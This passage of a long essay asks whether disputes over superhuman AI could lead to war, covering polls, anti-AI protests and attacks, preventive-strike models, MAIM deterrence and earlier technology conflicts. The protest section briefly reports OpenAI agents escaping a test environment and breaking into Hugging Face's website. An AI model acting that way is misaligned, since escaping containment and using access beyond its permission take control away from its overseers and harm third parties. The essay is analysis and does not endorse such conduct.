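If everyone who preferred a ban to standards counts as a Terran, and everyone who preferred no regulation to standards counts as a Cosmist, the two camps together make up at most 29 percent of likely voters. Most of the others want companies to build AI under rules. This differs greatly from the even and bitter split that de Garis inferred from his audiences, although the institute did not ask his question about godlike machines that might wipe out humanity.

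The last row supports de Garis more than the others do. When the AI Policy Institute did not offer safety standards as an option, most respondents preferred a temporary ban to no rules. The moderate majority therefore depends on people having a moderate option they find credible. If people stopped believing that any standard could make superhuman AI safe, many would probably move toward a ban. But opinion would then be lopsided, and a large majority can usually get its way by voting.

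These views do not yet divide sharply along party lines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on two surveys of American adults that year, with 1,330 respondents in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Unlike the AI Policy Institute, the center used a randomly sampled panel, which tends to represent the public better than volunteers do. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, calls the relative lack of partisan division on AI "particularly striking" because Americans disagree so deeply about almost everything else. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach to developing AI.

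A dispute that cuts across parties is harder to turn into a civil war, because neither party can take a side without losing some of its own supporters, and no region or institution belongs wholly to either side. But Levendusky also says that the public is waiting to see what politicians will do and that either party could gain by convincing voters it has the right approach. If one party made opposition to AI its cause and the other made AI a matter of national pride, the division could harden along party lines within a few elections.

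All of these polls come from the United States, and a worldwide war would also depend on opinion in China and elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute also found that few Americans expect expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. De Garis never predicted a war among people who believed artilects were far away, so he too would expect moderation in 2026.

### Protest, threats and violence

The groups that oppose superhuman AI are small but growing. PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, usually gained about 50 volunteers a week until the summer of 2026. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, the weekly number doubled after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It reached 681 in the week that a researcher left the AI company Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could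 kill everyone by the end of the decade. Pull The Plug, a group launched in January, has about 300 members and favors direct action. In one operation, it interrupted a London dinner with a banner and posted the video on Instagram.

De Garis expected builders and opponents to become enemies, but so far people who work in the technology industry are funding several of these opposition campaigns, including Pull The Plug.

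A much larger movement opposes data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Prophecy Gov, an AI startup, collected 10,202 public comments from 2026 meetings of 417 local governments. Tom's Hardware's *'America hates data centers,' new database reveals* (2026) reports that 90.5 percent of the comments were negative and that Republican and Democratic counties objected at almost the same rate. People who attend such meetings are not typical of the public. In a national sample, the Annenberg center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area. In the comments from the meetings, water was the most common concern, and only 21 percent mentioned AI. Most of these protesters are defending their town, and many would presumably be content if the company built somewhere else.

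Some opponents have turned to violence. Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined the American record in October. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, identified two attacks that met the center's definition of terrorism, both in April 2026. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) describes them in detail:

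- On April 6, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data center that Gibson supported. By late October, police had arrested nobody.
- On April 10, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and then went to the company's headquarters with kerosene and threatened to burn it down. He carried a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder.

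Neither attack killed anyone, and McCabe found no link between the attackers and no organization directing them.

Other incidents are harder to classify. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about ten people smashed the windows of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, in September. Graffiti on the building read "burn the data centers". Prosecutors charged five people over a plot to attack a sports event at the White House in June. Their grievances included data centers, according to the Miami Herald (2026), but the target had little to do with AI.

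Threats are far more common than attacks. CNN reporters found that police had responded to threats concerning data centers more than 100 times in a year, and ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI* reports that about 70 of these cases were alleged threats, acts of intimidation or planned assaults. They included more than ten bomb threats at construction sites. Hardly any led to violence. Police warnings also deserve some caution. In December 2025, an intelligence center in the Philadelphia area told other agencies that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centers, but The Intercept (2026) notes that the center admitted in the same bulletin to "a lack of specific information" about any such plans.

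The attack on Altman's home resembles de Garis's 2008 scenario, in which Terrans begin by assassinating the heads of AI companies. The suspect's motives also seem to fit. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes essays in which he warned of human extinction and praised the "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas. On PauseAI's chat server he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." That message from one frightened person matches de Garis's argument that the window for action is closing.

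Even so, a few attacks barely help us tell which forecast is right. In a large country with many guns, almost any heated issue leads to some violence, so we would expect incidents like these whether or not a war was coming. There would be better evidence for de Garis if a large organization, a political party or a substantial part of the public supported the attackers. The activist groups whose responses are known have instead rejected violence. A PauseAI moderator had warned the suspect that calls for violence would get him banned, and the group later removed him. *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Stop AI, which wants companies to stop developing the most advanced systems, condemned the attack on the day it happened.

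### Courts, councils and markets

Ordinary institutions such as courts handle most disputes over AI. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its shift toward profit, and in May 2026 an Oakland jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Two of his companies have also accused OpenAI of unlawfully protecting its position in the chatbot market. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that a Texas jury will hear that case in March 2027. A woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company replies that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

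People who can win at a council meeting or in an election have less reason to turn to violence, and local opponents of data centers often win. More than 500 towns now restrict data center construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*, and Amazon dropped plans for four facilities after a public outcry. Members of both parties have introduced bills to regulate AI, and data centers became an issue across party lines in the 2026 midterm elections, according to World Journal's *抗議數據中心升溫 全國爆數十起暴力恐嚇*.

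But none of these institutions has been asked to decide whether anyone may build superhuman AI. Musk and OpenAI both develop advanced AI and are fighting over who controls and profits from it. Courts can award damages for past harm, and a town can block a data center that may then be built in the next county, but neither remedy helps someone who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone wherever it is built. The peaceful record is therefore most convincing for disputes over water, electricity bills and market share, which would play little part in an artilect war. Only a national or international decision could settle whether superhuman AI may be built, and people who lost that decision would have more cause for despair than those who lose a zoning case.

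### The Luddites and nuclear power

Earlier disputes over technology suggest how violent such conflicts become. In 1811, textile workers in the English Midlands began smashing machines that employers were using to cut their wages. The movement spread north, where workers attacked mills and in 1812 shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament made machine breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. A few dozen people died over several years, most of them machine breakers who were hanged or were shot by soldiers or mill guards. Repression and a recovering economy ended the revolt.

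The forum critic was therefore right that the Luddites lacked power, but underestimated their willingness to fight. They lost because the state sided with the mill owners. Today's opponents of AI would face a similar imbalance of power, since AI now matters to the armed forces of the leading powers.

Nuclear power divided the public more evenly. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to open a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and 50.5 percent voted no. The government never switched the plant on, parliament banned nuclear power, and the losing side accepted the result. The vote settled a dispute over an expensive and frightening technology, even though the split was close to the 50 percent that de Garis treats as a warning of war.

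The dispute over nuclear power turned violent in the Basque Country, where the separatist group ETA adopted the campaign against a plant at Lemóniz. Between 1978 and 1982, ETA's bombs killed three workers, and its gunmen murdered two engineers who had led the project. The utility stopped work, the Spanish government suspended the project in 1984, and the plant never opened. Lemóniz differed from Zwentendorf because an armed organization that already existed for other reasons took up the cause. Officials in Colorado saw a similar risk in April 2026, when they warned that hostility to technology was attracting anarchists, violent environmentalists and white supremacists. A campaign like ETA's against AI companies is quite possible. It would be a serious crime wave, but even if it killed five hundred people, it would be far smaller than the war de Garis predicts.

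Both comparisons have the same weakness. Austria could give up nuclear power without worrying much about its neighbors' choices, since a reactor in Germany did not threaten Austrian independence. A country that gives up superhuman AI gains little safety if a rival builds it. Some opponents of nuclear power feared terrible accidents, but they did not believe that a single plant would exterminate humanity as soon as it opened.

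A second commenter in the forum discussion imagined an Israeli prime minister learning that an Iranian AI project will probably set off runaway self-improvement within two months. The commenter thought that many sane people would consider a secret decision to set it off a cause for war. Most of the arguments that the dispute can stay peaceful fail in this case. The two governments share no electorate and no court that both would obey, and two months is too short for people to get used to anything. Opponents of technology are usually weak, but the prime minister has an air force.

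Governments have already shown they can strike such targets. In October, a Ukrainian drone started a fire at a data center in Russia that housed two AI supercomputers owned by the technology company Yandex, and operations stopped, according to a Reuters report cited in Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*. Ukraine attacked it as part of an existing war, not out of opposition to AI.

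## The case that states could fight over AI

A government might attack a rival's AI program simply because it fears what the rival would do with superhuman AI. Political scientists have long studied how rising powers and nuclear weapons provoke this kind of fear, and since 2025 several have asked whether AI could too.

Most of them write about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a somewhat lower threshold than superhuman AI. The difference matters little here, because the arguments depend on how much power the technology would give its owner, and how quickly.

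### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight when a bargain would serve both better. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court can enforce the promise. Its rival knows the rising state will be able to demand more later, so the rival may attack while it still has a fair chance of winning, even though both sides would prefer a peace in which the rising state kept its word.

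War could happen even if neither government is aggressive or mistaken. The rising state's leaders may be sincere, but they cannot bind their successors. In the forum example, Israel could not enforce an Iranian guarantee once Iran's AI began to improve itself.

A simple model shows when the problem is bad enough to cause a war. Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide a prize, such as territory or influence, that is worth 1 in every period. If the declining state fights now, it wins the whole prize permanently with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>. The war also does lasting damage *c*, measured as a share of the prize, so fighting now is worth *p*<sub>1</sub> − *c* per period on average.

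If the declining state waits, the most its rival can offer is the entire prize today. Later, the rival will offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is *p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*, or nothing if that number is negative. Let *d* be the weight that the declining state gives to the future, which leaves 1 − *d* for the present. It attacks if

*p*<sub>1</sub> − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, *p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*).

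The right side is the value of the most generous deal the rising state can make without binding its future self. If that deal is worth less than war, no other offer will keep the peace. The table shows three cases in which the declining state has an even chance of winning today (*p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5) and cares mostly about the future (*d* = 0.9):

| Chance of winning later (*p*<sub>2</sub>) | Cost of war (*c*) | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Result |
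|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | War |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Peace |

War breaks out in the first case because the declining state is about to become almost helpless and the losses from fighting are fairly small. Larger losses or a smaller shift in power would prevent it. With *p*<sub>2</sub> at 0.05, the declining state attacks only if the losses from fighting are below 0.4.

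The model probably predicts too many wars. With the cost of war set at 0.2, the declining state would attack if it expected its chance of winning to fall from 50 percent to below about 42 percent, and states often decline that much without fighting. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it around 1900. The British did not expect the Americans to use their new strength to ruin them, whereas the rising state in the model always takes as much as it can.

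Real leaders would also be unsure how far power would shift. Suppose the declining state believes there is some chance that the rival's AI will reduce *p*<sub>2</sub> to 0.05, and that otherwise the balance will stay even. If war costs 0.2, the state attacks when it puts that chance above about 26 percent. If war costs 0.3, the threshold rises to about 44 percent, and at 0.4 or more the state does not attack even if it is certain of the shift. Leaders who think the rival's AI will most likely change nothing could still attack if they expect the cost of war to be low.

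### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons greatly increase what the United States and China would lose in a war with each other. If a state would lose as much in a nuclear exchange as the whole prize is worth, *c* is 1, and the state would not attack even if it were certain to win. A government that expected any strike on its rival's AI program to end in nuclear war would wait, however bleak its future looked.

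But a leader might expect a strike on a few data centers to cause nothing worse than a diplomatic crisis. If this leader saw a one-in-five chance of a nuclear exchange and almost no harm otherwise, the expected cost would be about 0.2, low enough for war in the table's first case. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. So although nuclear weapons are a strong reason not to start an all-out war, they are a weaker reason not to order an attack that is meant to stay limited.

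Nuclear weapons also make waiting better for the declining state. In the model, that state gets nothing once it can no longer profit from fighting, but a state that can destroy its rival's cities would not have to accept that. If its nuclear arsenal guaranteed it a quarter of the prize in every future period, waiting would be worth 0.325, and it would keep the peace even if its losses from war were only 0.2. Much therefore depends on whether the arsenal would still work against a rival with superhuman AI.

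### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power between nuclear states enough to justify a preventive attack. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume produced by the research organization RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. In his view, nuclear weapons changed international politics because they allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but it can deter an invasion by the United States. A rival with far better weapons or explosive economic growth would face the same threat of nuclear retaliation.

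Fearon compares war between conventional powers to wrestling, in which the stronger side can usually throw the weaker one. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. A state fighting for its survival would normally care more than one trying to dominate it.

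An owner of AGI could escape this situation in only two ways. One is to destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons in a single surprise attack. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so even a very intelligent machine would struggle to estimate its chance of success.

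The other way is a near-perfect defense. Fearon thinks the defender's problem is even harder, because the enemy can add decoys, use missiles that change course at random, or avoid missiles altogether. He notes that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and a desperate state might do the same with small nuclear devices. That state would also have time to prepare, since new weapons require factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who may disagree.

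Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI to overcome these obstacles by using sensors to locate nuclear weapons and swarms of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, regard this as possible but far from obvious. Many nuclear weapons use old technology and have no network connection to hack. Submarines are also hard to hear through moving seawater, and a smarter AI cannot recover a signal that never reaches its sensors. Goldstein and Salib are less sure about the systems that transmit launch orders, which a very capable AI might be able to attack.

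Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon treats superintelligence as too hard to define to be worth planning for. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon partly answers this by arguing that if AI can do anything physics allows, no defense is possible and racing for the technology makes no sense either, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. That is a good reason not to base policy on the assumption, but it does not show that the assumption is false. Fearon's argument is strongest for AI that is only somewhat better than the best human experts, and it weakens as the gap grows.

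Uncertainty about AI's abilities could make war less likely or more likely. The state leading the AI race would need to be confident that a disarming strike on a nuclear rival would work, so doubt could deter it from attacking. But a state that is losing the race needs only to fear that its arsenal might fail, and that fear could tempt it to attack the leader's data centers while AI's abilities are still uncertain.

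Efforts to preserve the arsenal could also be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect that frightened governments might give more officers the authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. A weak state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile large enough to damage the world's climate. Each measure makes deterrence harder to defeat but also makes an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

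Even if nuclear deterrence survives, a state that loses the race to AGI would be worse off. Nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high, and the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a state with AGI might win proxy wars almost at will, while its nuclear-armed rivals could still defend their own territory. If the United States were one of those rivals, it would lose much of its influence abroad. That loss would be serious, but it is a much weaker motive for risking nuclear war than the prospect of being conquered.

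### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to turn the temptation to attack into a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to the summary in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), rivals would respond with preventive sabotage if any state made an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI.

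A rival would have reason to interfere because the builders might lose control of their AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. In the model, the threat of interference is meant to keep *p*<sub>2</sub> from collapsing. A government that expects its rivals to disable any project that comes close to dominance has little to gain from starting one. Its rivals then have less to fear from the future and less reason to go to war.

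TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes what the policy would require of the United States. Washington would warn that any destabilizing AI project, especially one aimed at superintelligence, will provoke retaliation. To make the warning believable, it would strengthen its cyberattack capabilities and monitor foreign AI programs more closely. It would also tighten export controls on AI chips and try to stay competitive in AI.

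The comparison with mutual assured destruction is misleading in one respect, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, in peacetime, at a research project whose owner might say it was curing diseases. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the three RAND commentators, praises the proposal for starting a necessary debate but argues that the threat is not credible, has no clear threshold and would itself be destabilizing.

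The missing threshold is a serious problem because AI improves by degrees. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that the United States would not become supreme just because it built superintelligence a week before China. The size of the gap matters, and China would probably keep its independence if its own systems remained nearly as good. But a gap can widen slowly, and the trailing government could keep persuading itself to wait. It could also overestimate the gap and attack a project that posed no special danger.

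Outsiders would have trouble measuring the gap. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the Perry World House volume that rivals can estimate each other's computing power. They would find it much harder to learn what a data center is being used for or how good the algorithms are. A state that discovered a better training method could pull ahead without building anything visible to satellites.

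AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal against these critics. Rehman and his colleagues call threatened sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The defenders reply that this confuses self-defense with aggression, because a state that pursues dominance through superintelligence may already be committing an act of war. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need no new doctrine, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are part of their job even when little is at stake.

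This is a good answer to the charge that no government would prepare for sabotage, but it does not show that sabotage would stop a determined rival. A threat of mild, deniable disruption is believable, but the disruption might delay the project by only a few weeks. An attack severe enough to end the project would be hard to distinguish from the start of a war, and a leader might well refuse to order it. The proposal works only if some attack is damaging enough to matter and limited enough to use, and if both governments believe this. They would also have to trust that the threats will end once the dangerous project does, because otherwise the target gains nothing by giving in.

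The two sides of the debate also disagree about whether data centers should be vulnerable. Threats of sabotage work only if AI projects remain open to attack. Burdette and Demelash would instead spread AI development over protected sites with spare capacity, so that no attack on a few key places could stop it, according to *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark (2025). Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

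Resilience makes an attack less tempting by lowering its chance of success. But it also takes away a frightened government's means of stopping a rival without a full-scale war. The transition could be especially dangerous, since a government that saw a rival moving computers into hardened sites might strike before the work was finished. Protection is also expensive and hard to complete. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that an attacker can attack whatever remains exposed, and that even a small chance of success may be enough if the attacker has almost nothing to lose by trying.

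Brundage suggests a way to make the trigger clearer. He distinguishes an attack prompted by suspicion from a threat by a group of states to enforce safety rules published in advance. Under such rules, a government would know what it must not do and how to avoid punishment. But the states would first need to reach an agreement, and MAIM appeals to people who doubt that states can do so.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

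The RAND studies address the question most directly. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and found that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They kept that conclusion when they revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In both versions, they also judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The second version makes this comparison for preventive attacks rather than preventive wars, a useful distinction because the target of an attack may not fight back.

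The revised study, as Clark quotes it, lists four variables that shape leaders' judgment: the nature of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available preventive measures, their cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The model contains versions of the first three but takes the fourth for granted, since its rising state always uses its full strength. Leaders who expect tolerable treatment from a stronger rival have much less reason to attack than the model implies.

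The model offers one possible explanation for the finding about monopolies, which may seem odd because the state that lacks AGI has more to fear. Suppose a state that already has AGI would win a war now with probability 0.9 and expects this to fall to 0.5 when its rival catches up. It would attack at any cost below 0.8, twice the limit for the declining state in the earlier example. The monopolist has less to lose by waiting, but its much better chance of winning now means it can tolerate a costlier war.

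The American nuclear monopoly gives some reason to expect restraint from a state that alone has AGI, but not a strong one. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others proposed threatening war. But the United States had few bombs at first, and it expected the Soviet Union to take years longer than it did to build one. A state with AGI might have both better weapons and better information about its rival's progress.

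States have been more willing to attack rivals that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. The Soviet Union considered an attack in 1969, when China already had the bomb, and also held back. If governments treat AI the same way, the United States and China are unlikely to bomb each other's data centers. Data centers in countries without nuclear weapons, such as the ones American companies are building in the Gulf states, would be at greater risk.

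These cases also show that a successful strike may not end the threat. Iraq responded to the loss of its reactor by expanding a secret weapons program. An attack on data centers would leave the rival with its researchers and most of its knowledge, so it might delay the rival by only a year or two. In the model, a victorious attacker is permanently safe. A strike that only postpones the danger is worth much less, especially if it turns a cautious competitor into an enemy seeking revenge.

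Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers who have never seen superintelligent AI will probably dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. The targets of earlier preventive attacks were easier to recognize as military threats than AI, since the same system may write software, design drugs and plan battles. A trailing state might prefer to steal AI it could not develop, and some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

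China may not see itself as being in a race. Rendall and colleagues find little in its public statements or behavior to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that people and organizations associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story of a race. Mueller suggests in the Perry World House volume that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories, and destroying them would only hurt it.

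Rendall and colleagues still take the danger seriously, partly for reasons unrelated to the commitment problem. Analysts can count missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure or compare AI capabilities, so both sides might overestimate their strength. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning and expects losses from war equal to 15 percent of the prize's value, each will demand at least 55 percent of the prize. The two demands add up to 110 percent, so no peaceful division can satisfy both. Secret cyberattacks could make such errors worse, because a government might enter a crisis without knowing an enemy had compromised its systems.

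A race would also give leaders less time to think. The more armed forces automate their decisions, the faster a crisis can escalate, and leaders who fear losing their nuclear weapons may be quick to use them even if the fear is unfounded. These pressures are most likely to matter in an existing dispute such as the one over Taiwan, since a war there is easier to imagine than an attack on a laboratory without a prior crisis.

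### Risk, necessity and what leaders believe

With the numbers in the table's first case, the commitment problem means that no offer by the rising state can prevent the war. But governments can change those numbers by making an attack more damaging to the attacker or less effective, or by sharing access to the technology to keep the gap small. The war is therefore contingent by Ben-Menahem's standard, because modest differences in technology and policy separate the cases that end in war from those that do not.

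States can also work on the commitment problem, which exists only because nobody can enforce their promises to each other. Inspectors who could verify how each side used its chips would give warning of a broken agreement while the other side was still strong enough to respond. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help monitor such agreements, or even allow states to make binding ones. While such agreements remained possible, an attack would not be a last resort.

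The governments also share some interests that the model leaves out. If superhuman AI might escape human control, it could turn out to be worthless to whichever government gets it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games and finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. But that requires both governments to take the dangers seriously.

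The main obstacle to a peaceful arrangement is lack of time. Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, while the strategic situation in AI could change within weeks or months. If superhuman AI developed slowly, each side could test the other's good faith in small steps. After a sudden jump, the trailing government would have perhaps a few weeks to decide whether to accept a promise it couldn't enforce.

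Leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how fast the technology really advances. In passages that Clark quotes, the revised RAND study puts the odds of attack highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever reaches AGI first. They would also have to believe that the stronger rival would destroy them and that they could use force without starting a general war. Leaders who expect AI to spread slowly through armies and economies, or who think they could catch up, have little reason to strike.

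Clark sees a dilemma in this for people who advise governments. Keeping leaders ignorant of what AI could do seems reckless, but convincing them that it will decide the fate of nations makes an attack more likely. The case for racing has a similar problem, because a government that justifies a race by saying the winner will dominate the world gives its rivals a strong reason to attack before it wins. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might increase the pressure to act early, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

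American behavior in 2026 doesn't reflect a single view of how much depends on winning the AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. But the Trump administration has also repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that its survival depended on staying ahead would be very unlikely to let its main rival buy the means to catch up. That could change quickly if one country's AI visibly began to improve itself rapidly. Rendall and colleagues think the other country would be most willing to risk a nuclear war in that situation.

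## The case that another catastrophe comes first

The view that another catastrophe could halt AI development before any war over it rests on four premises:

1. Some technologies short of superhuman AI can wreck civilization.
2. These technologies exist already or will arrive before superhuman AI.
3. Nothing reliably prevents people from using them.
4. Their use would halt AI development.

If all four are true, another catastrophe could come first. How likely that is depends on how often such disasters happen and how soon superhuman AI arrives.

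Given nuclear weapons, it is fairly easy to accept that a sufficiently destructive technology already exists. Most of the literature is about why people might fail to prevent its use. Few authors ask whether a wrecked civilization would stop building AI, although the conclusion depends on the answer.

### Gubrud and Joy on self-replicating technology

Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) examines two technologies that he thought might arrive in the first few decades of this century. The first is the "assembler", a molecule-sized machine that could build almost anything, including copies of itself. The second is artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain and can replace people in nearly any industrial or military task.

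Gubrud supposed assemblers might copy themselves every 15 minutes, doubling their number each time until materials or energy ran out. A country that started an hour after its rival would be four doublings behind and have one-sixteenth as many machines. Gubrud thought a lead of even a few to one might guarantee a successful surprise attack. Each government would therefore want to start building first, and would fear that its rival had already started in secret.

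The two arsenals would then face each other at close range in the oceans and in orbit. An attacker that struck everywhere at once could destroy many enemy weapons before a warning reached the rest. The more weapons each side built, the closer together they would be, and the greater the advantage of shooting first. Gubrud expected such a crisis to end in a large war before the technology stabilized. This is the same commitment problem, but the balance of power shifts within hours.

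Gubrud's paper gives only partial support to the catastrophe-first view, because AI is one of the causes of the war he fears. He argued that human-level AI could automate arms production and create much the same instability without any assemblers. A war that began this way would be close to a war between states over AI. The catastrophe he describes would come before such a war only if nanotechnology alone caused it. As of 2026, nobody has built a self-replicating assembler, while AI coding agents already help engineers build new AI. If AI stays ahead of nanotechnology, a war caused by nanotechnology alone will not come before a war over AI.

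Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, worried more about individuals than about governments. Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction generally required rare materials, secret information or large facilities. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, the products of all three can copy themselves. An engineered virus can spread around the world from a single release, whether by a terrorist or through a laboratory accident.

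Joy doubted that defenses would work. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of artificial immune system to protect living things from runaway assemblers, but Joy thought it might attack the living things instead. He preferred to give up dangerous research, the proposal that Kurzweil answered. He found the most hope in the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended to other countries. But the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program until the country collapsed, so Joy's best example of prevention is also good evidence that prevention is unreliable.

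Bill Joy's predictions once supported the view that another catastrophe would come first. He thought the breakthrough that would make molecular assemblers possible was likely by about 2020, and that engineers might be able to build an intelligent robot by 2030. Assemblers still don't exist, but an intelligent robot by 2030 no longer looks far-fetched. Of the three technologies that worried him, only genetic engineering is still a strong candidate for causing a catastrophe before superhuman AI arrives.

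### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most general version of the worry comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

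According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns. Governments also cannot reliably solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade.

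To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In that case, a ban on nuclear physics would only have delayed the spread of the secret, and no government could have confiscated all the world's metal. Bostrom considers it a matter of luck that a real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

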